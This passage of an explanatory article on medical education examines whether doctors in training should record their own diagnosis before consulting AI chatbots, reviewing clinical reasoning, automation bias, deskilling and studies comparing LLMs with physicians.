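# Teaching Doctors to Use AI as a Second Opinion

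## How doctors learn to diagnose, and where AI now enters

Clinical reasoning is how a doctor gathers findings from a patient, forms possible explanations, tests them and decides what to do. Trainees (medical students, and qualified doctors still under supervision, whom American hospitals call residents and fellows) learn it over years, mostly by trying to diagnose real patients while a senior doctor checks their work. Since the end of 2022 they have also had access to large language models (LLMs), which are AI systems that learn from vast amounts of text and answer questions in ordinary language. ChatGPT is the best known. OpenEvidence, a chatbot for clinicians, draws on the medical literature and gives references. Either will turn a patient's age, symptoms and test results into a list of likely diagnoses within seconds, whether or not the user has thought about the patient yet.

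Many medical educators want trainees to record their own assessment before they look at that list. A clinician who works in this order uses AI as a second opinion rather than a first. The rule is mainly meant to protect learning, since a trainee who always reads the AI's answer first may never learn to reason without it. Whether it protects learning, and what drawbacks it has, depends on how people learn to diagnose well and on how good the tools are.

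### From symptoms to a diagnosis

Suppose a woman of 58 arrives at an emergency department short of breath. The doctor first takes a history, asking when the trouble began, what makes it worse, what illnesses she has had, what medicines she takes, and whether she has recently had an operation or made a long journey. The doctor then examines her and finds a fast pulse and a swollen calf. Next comes the differential diagnosis, a ranked list of conditions that could explain these findings, perhaps a clot in the lung, pneumonia and heart failure. The ranking depends only partly on likelihood, and some conditions stay on the list because missing them could kill the patient. Doctors call these "cannot-miss" diagnoses.

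The doctor then uses tests to distinguish between the possible diagnoses. Even a routine test is of little use if its result would be the same under both leading diagnoses. Each result makes a condition more or less likely, and sometimes a result fits none of them, so the doctor returns to the patient with new questions. Treatment can also test a diagnosis, because a patient who doesn't improve on the right drug for pneumonia may not have pneumonia.

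Greengrass (2026), in *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, distinguishes three ways doctors reason towards a diagnosis. In pattern recognition, the doctor sees the whole picture at once, which is quick and often appropriate but goes wrong with unusual patients. A doctor can also work through a scheme of branching questions, such as whether the red cells in anaemia are small, normal or large, and may err by leaving out a branch. In harder cases, the doctor keeps several hypotheses open and looks for evidence that would distinguish them, but can easily lose track of this reasoning when a shift changes or a laboratory result arrives late. Much diagnostic error comes from narrowing the possibilities too soon. *Using theory to interpret how senior clinicians define, learn, and teach* describes one version, which psychologists call "search satisficing", in which a doctor rules out other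 causes early or on too little information.

### How trainees learn to do it

Experienced doctors recognise disease quickly because they have learned many of what researchers call illness scripts. *Using script theory to cultivate illness script formation and clinical reasoning* (Lubarsky, Dory and colleagues, 2015) describes these as networks of knowledge into which a physician can fit new information. A script contains the conditions that make a disease more likely, the fault in the body and the consequences a doctor can observe. For example, the script for a clot in the lung might link recent surgery or weeks in bed to a clot that travels from a leg vein and blocks an artery in the lung, with sudden breathlessness, a racing pulse and one swollen calf as the signs and symptoms. Feltovich and Barrows introduced the idea in the 1980s. According to *Clinical reasoning in pharmacy*, students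 start to form scripts from case exercises and patient encounters, and keep refining them with experience.

Trainees on a hospital ward build scripts through a routine. The trainee sees a patient alone, writes up the findings and commits to a leading diagnosis with reasons. The trainee then presents the case to a senior doctor, who asks why it could not be something else, points out a finding the trainee overlooked and often goes back to examine the patient with the trainee. Over the next few days, the test results and the patient's progress show who was right. This correction depends on the trainee first committing to a diagnosis that could be wrong. If the trainee merely agrees with the senior doctor, there is no mistake to correct, and the gap in the trainee's knowledge remains.

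The apprenticeship has never worked especially well. *Fostering clinical reasoning ability in preclinical students* lists its weaknesses: too few patients to practise on, irregular and inconsistent expert feedback, and little time to reflect. *Teaching clinical reasoning to undergraduate medical students by illness script method* cites a survey of 123 directors of internal-medicine clerkships (the hospital placements of American medical students), who found that students didn't have an adequate grasp of the basic concepts. An AI tutor that is patient and always available might fill some of these gaps. The trouble is that trainees can most easily use it just before they commit to a diagnosis.

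### What makes an opinion a second one

In ordinary medicine, a second opinion is another doctor's conclusion about the same patient, scan or tissue sample. It may confirm, refine or overturn the first. It is useful because two people seldom make the same mistake for the same reason, provided the second works from the findings and not from the first doctor's conclusion.

A second opinion catches more missed diagnoses when it is formed independently of the first. Suppose two doctors each miss a certain disease in one patient out of five. If their misses are unrelated, both will miss it in one patient out of 25. If the second doctor reads the first one's note and goes along with it, the pair still miss it in one patient out of five, and those patients now have a wrong answer endorsed by two doctors. Real pairs of doctors fall somewhere in between, since a misleading X-ray can fool both. Disagreement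 is the useful signal, and it can only arise if each opinion has a chance to form. A doctor who writes down a differential before opening the AI's list can compare the two. If she opens the AI's list first, she cannot tell afterwards how much of it she would have thought of herself.

Raja-Elie Abdulnour, an intensive-care physician at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, described a case of the first kind in *What the next generation of doctors needs to know about AI*, a WBUR radio programme from December 2025. His patient was on a ventilator with pneumonia of uncertain type. After a test came back positive for streptococcus, the team wanted to switch from broad antibiotics, which act on many bacteria, to a narrow one that targets only streptococcus. But Abdulnour had seen the same patient a few months earlier with the same symptoms and the same positive test, and treatment for streptococcal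 pneumonia had not worked. He wondered whether the test was picking up traces of an old infection. Such false positives occur in about 3% to 4% of patients, according to the programme. He was the most senior doctor in the unit that day, so he asked OpenEvidence. It answered that the result could be a false positive and cited sources. He read the whole answer, looked at the references and told the team to keep the broad antibiotics. The patient improved enough to come off the ventilator, and later tests supported Abdulnour's decision.

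Abdulnour already had his doubt before he asked the AI, because he remembered an earlier illness. A trainee new to the unit would not have had that memory, and one who simply typed in the positive test might well have received the standard advice to narrow the drugs. Abdulnour also asked a pointed question, so the answer was closer to a check on one suspicion than to a fresh reading of the whole case. This is also a single success reported by the doctor who had it, so it doesn't show how often the same tool would have supported a mistaken doubt.

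### Names for what can go wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite evidence against it, or to miss what the machine fails to flag. Reading an electrocardiogram (ECG), the trace of the heart's electrical activity, is a good example because ECG machines have printed their own interpretations for decades. A doctor who sees "normal" on the printout may overlook the faint signs of an early heart attack. Anchoring is the tendency to let the first answer seen influence every later judgement. It can happen without a machine, such as when a doctor reads a diagnosis in a referral letter. With AI, a trainee who reads "panic attack" at the top of a chatbot's list may mistake the patient's racing pulse for a sign of panic when the cause is a clot in the lung.

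The rule that doctors think first keeps the AI's answer from anchoring their initial diagnosis. It protects less against automation bias, because a doctor can reach the right diagnosis alone, then see a wrong one from the AI and switch to it.

Cognitive offloading means handing a mental task to a tool, as when a resident pastes a long hospital record into a chatbot and asks for the main problems. Doctors have always done some of this, for example with drug handbooks. Greengrass worries more about "metacognitive offloading", in which the clinician also stops judging whether the tool's answer is sound and fits the patient.

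The remaining terms concern skill over months and years, and all are judged by unaided performance, meaning how well a clinician does without the AI. Deskilling is the loss of a skill through disuse. El Tarhouny and Farghaly (2026), in *Deskilling dilemma*, describe it as a gradual erosion of independent clinical reasoning. A cardiologist who has spent years approving the software's ECG readings may find that she can no longer read a difficult trace herself. Never-skilling is the failure to acquire a skill because a tool performed it throughout training, as would happen to a junior who has never read a trace without the software's label. One clinician interviewed for *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications* spoke of worries about juniors "born into that system". Mis-skilling is the learning of wrong patterns from AI errors or biases accepted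 without checking. For example, a student whose chatbot keeps ranking heart attack low for women with nausea and jaw pain may come to do the same at the bedside.

Quinn (2026), in *AI In Dental Education*, takes these last distinctions from a *Nature Medicine* Perspective by Ke and colleagues. He calls the argument for never-skilling theoretical, though early signs from outside clinical work support it. He holds training programmes more responsible than students, because the programmes let people advance on performance they could not repeat without the AI.

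### How well the tools diagnose on their own

The closest thing to a test on real patients comes from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, took 76 randomly selected emergency cases and froze the written record at three moments. They gave each version to two attending physicians (fully qualified senior doctors) and to o1, an OpenAI model built to work through a problem in steps before answering. Two other attending physicians graded the differentials without knowing which came from a person. These are the shares of cases in which the list contained the exact diagnosis or one very close to it:

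| Moment | o1 | First doctor | Second doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage, on arrival | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| After the emergency doctor's assessment | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The triage row equals 51 patients for the model and 42 and 38 for the two doctors. By admission, the model's lead over the better doctor had shrunk to two patients, and only the differences at the first two moments were statistically significant. The graders agreed on just 54% of their scores, but they could hardly ever tell the model's lists from the doctors'.

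The same team ran its other experiments on written cases, mostly with an earlier version of the model, o1-preview. One measured how well written assessments set out their reasoning. The model got full marks on 78 of 80 responses, compared with 28 of 80 for attending physicians and 16 of 72 for residents. Teachers can therefore no longer assume that a trainee did the reasoning in a polished write-up.

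Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024), in *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, had made a bolder claim in the preprint of this study, and the word "superhuman" did not survive into the published title. Outside experts trimmed the claim further. Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of machine learning at the University of Surrey, pointed out in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* that the emergency task was to write a second-opinion differential, with no real-time decisions and no patient to manage. The model saw only text. Adam Rodman, one of the senior authors, conceded in KIOS's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than ER doctors* (2026) that it would probably have done less well with the records of someone who had spent a month in hospital. (Abdulnour, the physician with the pneumonia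 patient, is also among the authors.)

About two weeks before the *Science* paper, Rao and colleagues at Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, published a study in *JAMA Network Open* that seems to point the other way. They tested 21 general-purpose LLMs on 29 vignettes and collected 16,254 responses. HealthDay (2026) reported that every model had a failure rate above 0.80 on differential diagnosis and below 0.40 on final diagnosis. Mass General Brigham's *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities* puts correct final diagnoses above 90%, apparently using a different measure of accuracy. The researchers released each case in stages, starting with age, sex and symptoms, and moved on even when a model had failed the previous stage.

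Much of the conflict comes from differences in scoring. Brodeur's team used the Bond scale, which runs from zero to five and gives five to any list that contains the exact diagnosis, even if other entries are wrong. In the Rao study, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses*, medical students used the MSD Manual, a standard medical reference, to judge whether the model had produced an appropriate differential. A list can include the true disease and still omit two others that a careful doctor would want to rule out. One of Brodeur's results fits this reading. When the team counted how many cannot-miss diagnoses appeared on the lists at triage, o1-preview's median was 0.92, which was not significantly better than the residents'.

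Rao's team also compared the models only with each other, not with doctors, so we don't know how residents would have scored on the same marking scheme. In both studies, the models did worse when they had less information. In the Boston study, the doctors did too, and their performance declined more than the models' did. The Rao result may be more relevant to trainees, because a differential that happens to contain the right answer can help a patient and still be a poor example of how to build a differential.

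Both studies tested models that developers have since replaced. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024 and o1 that December, and Rao's tests ran through 2025. Newer models generally beat older ones in the Rao study, although overall scores fell in a fairly narrow range, from 0.64 to 0.78. *LLMs fall short on clinical reasoning tasks* notes as a further limit that the researchers did not let the models search the literature or consult guidelines, which products like OpenEvidence do.

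That product was at the centre of a dispute in June 2026. Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone, a New York hospital, published a comparison in *Nature Medicine* of two clinical chatbots, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, with three general models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The general models did better on all three tests. Two of the tests used public question sets, totalling 500 questions, and other AI models graded the answers. Peer reviewers objected that the general models had probably seen the answers in training. The researchers then added 100 questions drawn from real physicians' queries, and three doctors from a panel of twelve ranked each answer blind. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports that OpenEvidence demanded a retraction and alleged an undisclosed conflict of interest, which Oermann rejects, and that UpToDate called the sample too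 small and the study impossible to reproduce. A later preprint found that OpenEvidence did better, but the company had helped design the data collection and paid the doctors who did the rating.

The doctors' blind ranking is the strongest part of the *Nature Medicine* study, though the doctors may have favored fluent prose. Rodman, who was not involved in the study, told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence for simple look-ups, such as a drug dose, and a general model when he wants a second opinion on a tricky case. Trainees who treat the two as interchangeable may end up using a look-up tool for diagnosis.

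The newest study, published in *Science* in October 2026, also found the largest gap between AI and doctors. Microsoft tested MAI-DxO, a system in which one model plays a panel of five doctors. One proposes and re-ranks diagnoses, one picks tests, one looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, one watches costs and one checks the work. On 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system reached the right diagnosis about 83% of the time, against about 36% for doctors who were free to look things up, according to *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026) on 凤凰网, a Chinese news site. Unlike o1 in the Boston study, MAI-DxO had to choose its own tests as each case unfolded.

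One case was a patient with repeated falls, weak legs, easy bruising, bleeding gums and lost teeth. GPT-5 on its own ordered a series of tests for nerve disease and ended with a vague explanation involving several factors. The panel connected the gum and tooth problems with an earlier stomach bypass and a diet with almost no fruit, ordered a vitamin C test and found scurvy. The researchers saw GPT-5 and o3, another OpenAI model, stick to a first idea in other cases too when used alone. A single chatbot's answer may therefore be the product of anchoring, and a trainee who starts from that answer would then anchor on the same idea.

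The AI's margin over doctors should be discounted. *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (Revell, 2026) makes clear that the human group consisted of generalists, and the journal's cases are puzzles that a generalist would normally pass to a specialist. *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (International Business Times UK, 2026) adds that the test was a simulation, and that Microsoft plans to try the system next with real patients at an American medical centre. None of these studies measured what happens when a doctor reads the AI's answer before deciding, and Greengrass points to randomised trials in which a strong model did not necessarily improve doctors' decisions.

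## The arguments for and against reasoning before consulting AI

Supporters of reasoning before consulting AI make three claims. A doctor who has already reasoned through a case can catch the AI's mistakes. A trainee who reasons first gets the practice that builds skill. And anyone who must answer for a decision should have their own reasons for it. These claims are independent. A more accurate AI, for instance, weakens the claim about catching mistakes but barely affects the one about practice.

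### Catching the AI's mistakes

In a hypothetical group of 100 patients, a doctor working alone would diagnose 80 correctly and an AI would diagnose 90 correctly. Their errors are independent, so the patients the AI misdiagnoses are no harder than average for the doctor. She therefore correctly diagnoses 72 of the 90 patients the AI gets right and 8 of the 10 it gets wrong.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
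|---|---|---|
| Doctor right | 72 | 8 |
| Doctor wrong | 18 | 2 |

The 8 patients in the top right corner are the ones for whom she can correct the AI's error. If she writes down her diagnosis before looking at the AI's, all 8 appear as disagreements. If she instead reads the AI's answer first and accepts it unexamined for three patients out of four, she can catch only 2 of the 8 errors, because she never works out her own diagnosis for the other 6.

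When she and the AI disagree, she learns only that at least one of them is wrong. In 26 cases one answer is right and the other wrong, and she has to choose between them. If she always deferred to the AI, 90 patients would get the right diagnosis. Both are right in 72 cases, so to do better than 90 she must settle more than 18 of the 26 disagreements correctly, or 69%. This means she must overrule the AI rightly more often than she overrules it wrongly. If she tossed a coin each time, she would get 85 right on average, which is better than the 80 she manages alone but worse than the AI without her.

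The next table gives correct diagnoses out of 100, rounded. The figures for the doctor who reads the AI first rest on the rather generous assumption that she judges the remaining quarter of her patients as well as she would have without seeing the AI's answer.

| Disagreements settled correctly | Doctor thinks first | Doctor reads AI first and adopts three quarters unexamined |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 85 | 89 |
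| 69% | 90 | 90 |
| 80% | 93 | 91 |
| 100% | 98 | 92 |

Thinking first lets a doctor who settles every disagreement with the AI correctly get 6 more patients right than she would by copying it, but a doctor who settles disagreements poorly gets fewer right. Trainees are the most likely to do worse than the AI alone. A trainee who would be right about 60 of the 100 patients on his own disagrees with the AI on 42, and must settle more than 36 of those disagreements correctly (86%) to do better than the AI.

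In practice, though, the doctor's and the AI's errors overlap. If their accuracy stays at 80% and 90% but both are wrong on 6 of the same patients instead of 2, the doctor can correct the AI on only 4 patients. To beat the AI, she has to settle more than 14 of 18 disagreements correctly (78%). If she misses every case that the AI misses, she can't correct any of its errors, and she does harm every time she overrules it. Agreement is also less reassuring, because as many as 6 of 82 shared diagnoses could be wrong, compared with at most 2 of 74 when errors are independent.

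*Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* shows how far the errors of doctors and an AI model overlapped. The researchers gave 40 cases to intermediate-level doctors, senior doctors and Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, and counted a group of doctors as right when more than half of its members were. Everyone was right in 16 cases, the seniors and the model in 7, the model alone in 13 and nobody in 4. Neither group of doctors was right in a case the model got wrong, so the groups' first opinions could not have corrected any of its errors. After seeing the model's answers, however, the seniors correctly diagnosed one case that the model had got wrong, a rare disorder of the rib cage called asphyxiating thoracic dystrophy.

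Rare diseases are close to the hardest test of the independence argument, because a doctor may never have seen the condition, while the model was probably trained on text about it. Counting by majority also hides individual doctors who were right. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* gives the argument more support. Across more than 2,000 vignettes, mixed groups of physicians and LLMs beat individual physicians, single LLMs, and groups of only physicians or only LLMs, because physicians and LLMs had different strengths. So physicians do know things that LLMs miss, but one doctor with one chatbot must decide alone which of two answers to believe, which is harder than pooling many answers.

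### Practice at producing a differential

The learning argument is about the patients a trainee will see years from now. In *Don't let AI steal your first thought* (2026), Nguyen imagines a trainee who opens the record of a new patient whose symptoms don't fit together and asks an AI for the most likely differential before writing a word. The AI's list may well be right, but the trainee has skipped building a first explanation. Nguyen warns that if this happens with every patient, it could lead to never-skilling, where the trainee never learns to reason through a diagnosis independently. Such a trainee might first have to diagnose a patient without AI when the system stops working.

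Chest pain shows how demanding the first step is. Nguyen cites a study of about 42.6 million American emergency visits for chest pain. Only 5.1% ended in a diagnosis of acute coronary syndrome, the group of conditions that includes heart attack, and more than half had causes outside the heart. A trainee has to recall several possible causes unprompted and keep considering the dangerous ones even though most patients don't have them.

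Vaishya and Vaish (2026), in *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery*, describe a resident planning treatment for a complicated fracture near a joint. If an AI supplies the fracture type and a way of fixing the bone before the resident has proposed a plan, the resident may become very good at checking answers without learning to produce them. An experienced surgeon can test the AI's advice against years of cases, but Vaishya and Vaish fear that a trainee will use it as the framework for their own reasoning.

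Learning to check an AI's differential requires at least some training in producing one. Ganjoo, quoted in *Could using AI erode a doctor's ability to think?*, an article from the Association of American Medical Colleges, expects medicine to stop rewarding whoever knows the most facts and start rewarding whoever can challenge the AI's output and override it. That could be an argument for training doctors only to check, but to notice a diagnosis missing from the AI's list, a trainee must be able to produce a differential. Suppose a chatbot offers pneumonia, heart failure and asthma for the breathless woman with the swollen calf. A trainee could weigh each diagnosis against the findings, rank all three sensibly and still miss the clot in her lung.

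LLMs may make the problem worse than older software did. A conventional decision-support system might print a sepsis risk of 78% and leave the doctor to interpret it. An LLM writes a full account, with causes, a differential and a plan. In *Reclaiming human clinical reasoning in generative AI-enabled healthcare*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) suggest that a doctor who reads such an account first evaluates its explanation instead of building one. They call this "narrative cognitive substitution" and predict that, if it is real, doctors who see the AI's text first will come up with fewer and less varied hypotheses, catch fewer planted errors, and do worse for a while when they lose the AI. To show this, researchers would need a comparison group that does the same task before seeing any AI text.

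Xu and colleagues call the benefit of thinking first a hypothesis. Ortiz-Prado and Vasconez-Gonzalez (2026), in *When AI Becomes the First Consultant*, recommend that students reason before they consult AI, but they also describe the expected effects as conceptual, not established. The learning argument therefore has a plausible mechanism, but experiments are needed to test whether trainees learn less when AI helps them.

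Educational psychology also offers a reasonable objection to reasoning before consulting AI. Greengrass discusses the "expertise reversal effect", in which guidance that helps beginners becomes useless or even disruptive once they have a mental framework of their own. This seems to favour giving beginners the AI's answer first, because a student who has never heard of a disease can't put it on a list of possible diagnoses and may learn very little from half an hour of guessing. *Flight rules for clinical AI*, an article that draws lessons from aviation, recommends almost the reverse, that medical training should perhaps restrict trainees' access to AI until they have basic clinical competence.

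The two positions are closer if "guidance" means teaching. A worked example can teach a beginner why a swollen calf suggests a clot, whereas a ranked list of diagnoses for a current patient gives the answer and may leave out the explanation. Beginners may well need worked examples before they attempt a differential diagnosis, and an AI could provide them. The rule about thinking first makes sense once students know enough to attempt an answer and learn from their mistakes.

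In *The outsourcing of thought to artificial intelligence*, Kaye (2026), a third-year medical student at the University of British Columbia, defends the discomfort of trying to reason before consulting AI. She argues that the pause when no answer comes makes a student weigh the information and form a hypothesis. After a few months of using AI for her studies, she found it hard to remember what she had read a month earlier. This is one student's impression, with no comparison, but it matches the mechanism that Nguyen and Xu's team propose.

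### Being able to answer for the decision

*Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement* (Kempt and Nagel, 2021) made the argument from responsibility before ChatGPT was released. It starts from what happens when two doctors disagree. Each counts as the other's equal, so neither may dismiss the other's view. They exchange reasons, and the doctor in charge, who bears the responsibility, must be able to justify her final diagnosis. A machine that gives a diagnosis without reasons cannot take part in this exchange, because she can't persuade it to change its diagnosis or identify where it went wrong. If she adjusts its settings until the output looks sensible, she has only confirmed what she already believed.

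Kempt and Nagel propose a "rule of disagreement", under which the doctor makes a diagnosis and the AI checks it. She goes ahead if the two agree, but another physician must give an opinion if they conflict. They compare the AI to a trusted colleague who sends in a dissenting diagnosis and then dies before anyone can discuss it. They argue that the doctor in charge could not simply adopt that diagnosis, however good the colleague's record, because the colleague can no longer answer for it.

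Since their rule requires the doctor to be able to justify her own diagnosis, they conclude that she should not turn to the AI for an initial one. In a 2021 blog post, *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions*, they warned that a doctor could get round this by looking at the AI's diagnosis and then reverse-engineering one of her own to fit. To prevent this, they proposed software that only responds to a diagnosis the doctor has already made, and they appealed to professional ethics.

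Jongsma and Sand (2022), in *Agree to disagree*, think Kempt and Nagel require too little scrutiny when the doctor and the AI agree. Two doctors may reach the same diagnosis for different reasons, or by luck, and they can find out whether they really agree only by comparing their reasons. A doctor who takes the AI's matching answer as confirmation therefore also has to justify doing so. In the 100-case example, the rule of disagreement would require another physician for 26 to 28 patients, depending on whether the doctor and the AI give the same wrong answer in the last two cases. If agreement also requires a further opinion, all 100 patients would need one, and using the AI would add work to every diagnosis. Jongsma and Sand see this as a considerable reason to reject the rule of disagreement. They would prefer to make AI easier to interpret and teach doctors to oversee it.

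When at most 2 of the 74 diagnoses on which the doctor and the AI agree are wrong, Kempt and Nagel can reasonably let the doctor proceed. But the figure is that low only because she reached her diagnosis alone and her errors are unrelated to the AI's. A doctor who adopts the AI's diagnosis after reading it will always agree with the AI, so her agreement adds no evidence. Jongsma and Sand's worry is therefore most serious where doctors read the AI's diagnosis before forming their own, which strengthens the case for having the doctor diagnose first, as Kempt and Nagel wanted.

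*The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026), a later article by the same two philosophers and a third, tests the rule on treatment. A 75-year-old with kidney disease and a history of bleeding in the gut has a small clot in the lung. A hypothetical AI recommends a full dose of blood thinners. The doctor, who has seen that the patient is stable and afraid of bleeding, prefers to monitor closely. Consulting another doctor could delay urgent treatment, and that doctor might recommend something different from both. Pozzi and colleagues think the doctor could reasonably settle on a short course of blood thinners, which neither she nor the AI had first proposed. They reject any standard protocol for such conflicts. Even so, her compromise depended on having her own plan to weigh against the AI's.

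LLMs have weakened one of Kempt and Nagel's premises since they wrote, because a doctor can now ask a chatbot for its reasons and question it much as she would question a colleague. She might then be able to justify a diagnosis that she first got from the AI. But the reasons a chatbot gives may not be what produced its answer, and a trainee can repeat them without being able to defend them. A senior doctor can test this fairly easily by adding a new finding to the case and asking the trainee what changes.

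Kempt and Nagel also consider the view that accuracy is enough to justify relying on AI. Doctors already prescribe drugs whose workings nobody fully understands, and a doctor who follows a certified and highly accurate machine into an error seems less to blame than one who errs unaided. They reply that a good track record doesn't excuse the doctor in charge from making a diagnosis, because otherwise nobody could answer for a mistake. Vaishya and Vaish make the same argument about surgeons. Xu and colleagues find this paradoxical because the physician remains accountable while systems she did not design and cannot fully inspect shape what she considers.

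Ordinary people also seem to care about the order. In an experiment in *Nature Health*, mock jurors judged a radiologist who missed a brain bleed on a CT scan that an AI had correctly flagged as abnormal. According to the American managed care journal AJMC (2026), 282 adults took part online. The patient was 50 and had signs of a stroke, and the scan was meant to rule out bleeding before the treating doctor gave a blood-thinning drug called t-PA. The drug made the bleed worse. Some participants read that the radiologist had looked at the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, while others read that he had looked both before and after. *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, from Penn State, reports that jurors were almost 50% more likely to side against the radiologist who looked only once.

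The radiologist missed the same bleed in both versions and the patient suffered the same damage, so the jurors were rewarding a procedure that made no difference to the patient. Bernstein, one of the researchers, told AJMC that reading twice takes longer but should reduce liability when a radiologist misses something. A hospital could therefore adopt the rule for legal protection even if it never improved a diagnosis. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which jurors also responded to the AI's error rate. When both the radiologist and the AI had missed the bleed, half the participants sided with the patient, but only a third did once they knew how often the AI's negative results were wrong.

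### When the AI is the better diagnostician

The harder objection is that doctors may make a good AI's diagnoses less accurate. If the AI diagnoses 98 of the same 100 patients correctly and the doctor still diagnoses 80, insisting on her own judgement would leave more patients misdiagnosed. If their errors are independent, she can correct the AI on fewer than 2 of the 100 patients, and she must settle more than 92% of their disagreements correctly to do better than accepting the AI's answer every time.

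Doctors already seem to leave good answers from AI unused. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a randomised trial from 2024 in which 50 physicians worked through up to six vignettes in an hour. Those with access to an LLM had a median score of 76% for diagnostic reasoning, against 74% for those with conventional resources, a difference that could easily be chance. The LLM on its own scored 16 percentage points above the conventional group. The physicians may have rejected the LLM's advice or not known how to ask for it.

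One objection to reasoning first is that a clinician may then overrule a correct AI and harm the patient. Pozzi and colleagues illustrate the risk with a 2015 accident at Alton Towers in England, where five people were seriously injured on a rollercoaster after a member of staff overruled the computerised safety system. They concede that hardly anyone has studied the medical equivalent, and they think researchers often exaggerate how accurate medical AI is in practice. The objection still holds in principle, and the accuracy argument for thinking first will weaken if the tools go on improving faster than doctors do.

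The learning argument is stronger, because a trainee can reason first without having the final say. She can write down a differential, open the AI's list, and then accept the AI's diagnosis unless the supervising doctor finds good grounds against it. That way she gets practice while the patient still benefits from the AI's greater accuracy. One danger is that people can become attached to an answer they have committed to, so a trainee who writes down "pneumonia" may defend it longer than she should. Another is that trainees may learn from the AI's mistakes. In the original example, the AI would be wrong in 8 cases where the doctor was right, so trainees still need a senior colleague and the patient's later progress to find out which diagnosis was wrong.

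The rule also takes time. In the 2024 trial, physicians with the LLM spent 519 seconds on each case and the others spent 565, a difference too small to show that the LLM saved time. The trial doesn't show how long a written first assessment would take on a ward. If it took two minutes a patient, a doctor who saw 30 patients would spend an hour on these assessments. In a cardiac arrest, doctors shouldn't delay asking for help to write a differential diagnosis. Kempt and Nagel accept that their rule gives up much of the efficiency that makes AI attractive. They make an exception for places with no doctors, where they think the need for any diagnosis outweighs worries about responsibility.

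Poor access to care can also support the rule. Ortiz-Prado and Vasconez-Gonzalez, who work in Ecuador, point out that many rural and low-income areas have no dependable internet, devices or AI service. A doctor who trained with AI always available may be posted to a clinic where the connection fails, and her patients will then depend on how well she works without AI.

The boldest objection is that medicine has lost skills before without harming patients. Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and an executive at the MetroHealth System in Ohio, gives an example in Tanner (2026), *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, a *Newsweek* article. He used to worry that young surgeons trained in keyhole and robotic surgery wouldn't be able to fix complications because they didn't know how to open an abdomen. Fifteen or twenty years later, he said, the technology has improved so much that they can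 deal with many of those complications without open surgery.

This is a surgeon's recollection with no figures on outcomes, and it refers to "many" complications, not all. It still fairly challenges the assumption that every skill is worth keeping, since doctors no longer need to taste urine for sugar. But the comparison with diagnosis is weaker than it looks. Surgeons who gave up one way of reaching an organ could still see when an operation was going badly, whereas a doctor who never learned to reason towards a diagnosis would lack the skill to notice that the AI had failed. Chehade's surgeons also kept practising the technique that replaced the old one, but a trainee who reads the AI's answer first isn't practising a new way to diagnose.

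Even so, the learning argument has limits. If AI became so reliable and widely available that a doctor's check no longer helped anyone, unaided diagnosis might decline, as open surgery did in Chehade's story. Eric Poon, the chief health information officer at Duke Health, asked at the same *Newsweek* event which skills doctors need to retain. For diagnosis, the answer depends partly on how often the AI fails and partly on whether anyone without the skill would notice the failures. The argument also requires only that trainees reason first often enough to learn, not that every doctor do so before consulting AI about every patient. A supervisor can choose cases where a few extra minutes do no harm.

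## Trials that compared AI before and after the doctor's own assessment

Researchers can test part of this argument by randomising doctors to see an AI's answer either before or after making their own assessment, then comparing how well the two groups diagnose the same cases. Everett, Bunning and colleagues did this with 70 American physicians in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, published in 2026.

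### The studies that led to the trial

Everett's team followed up the 2024 trial by Ethan Goh, Robert Gallo and colleagues, in which access to an LLM made little difference to physicians' diagnostic reasoning. The model, OpenAI's GPT-4, had a median score of 92% on its own. Goh's team suspected that the physicians who used it scored lower because they didn't know how to question it well, and about a third of the participants had never used generative AI before. The trial didn't require any group to consult the model before or after making their own assessment, so it couldn't show whether the order mattered.

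*Who Goes First?* (2022), by Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues, studied veterinary radiologists. Everett and colleagues cite it as evidence that radiologists anchor on an AI's reading when they see it before making their own. The effect could be weaker or stronger in general medicine, because a radiologist looks for abnormalities in an image that is already complete, whereas a physician has to think of diseases that nobody has mentioned.

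### Seventy physicians, two orders

Of the 70 physicians, 39 were residents and 31 were attendings, nearly all in internal medicine. Each had an hour to work through up to six vignettes, which were based on real patients and had never been published, so they could not have been in the model's training data. For each case, the physicians named three plausible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, chose a final diagnosis and proposed up to three next steps. Two physicians graded each response out of 19 points without knowing which group it came from.

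The AI was a version of GPT-4 with long custom instructions. It assessed the case, then produced a table that set its diagnoses beside the doctor's, showed where they agreed and disagreed, and criticised each diagnosis. The doctor could then discuss the case with it. In the AI-first group, 27 doctors pasted in the vignette and read the AI's assessment before writing their own. In the AI-second group, 43 doctors answered first, using ordinary references such as PubMed or Google. They then pasted the vignette and their answers into the AI, read its response and revised or kept their answers.

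| How the case was assessed | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Doctor with conventional resources | 75% |
| Doctor first, AI second | 82% |
| AI first, doctor second | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

(The AI's median score was 89.5%, which is why the trial's abstract puts its accuracy at 90%.)

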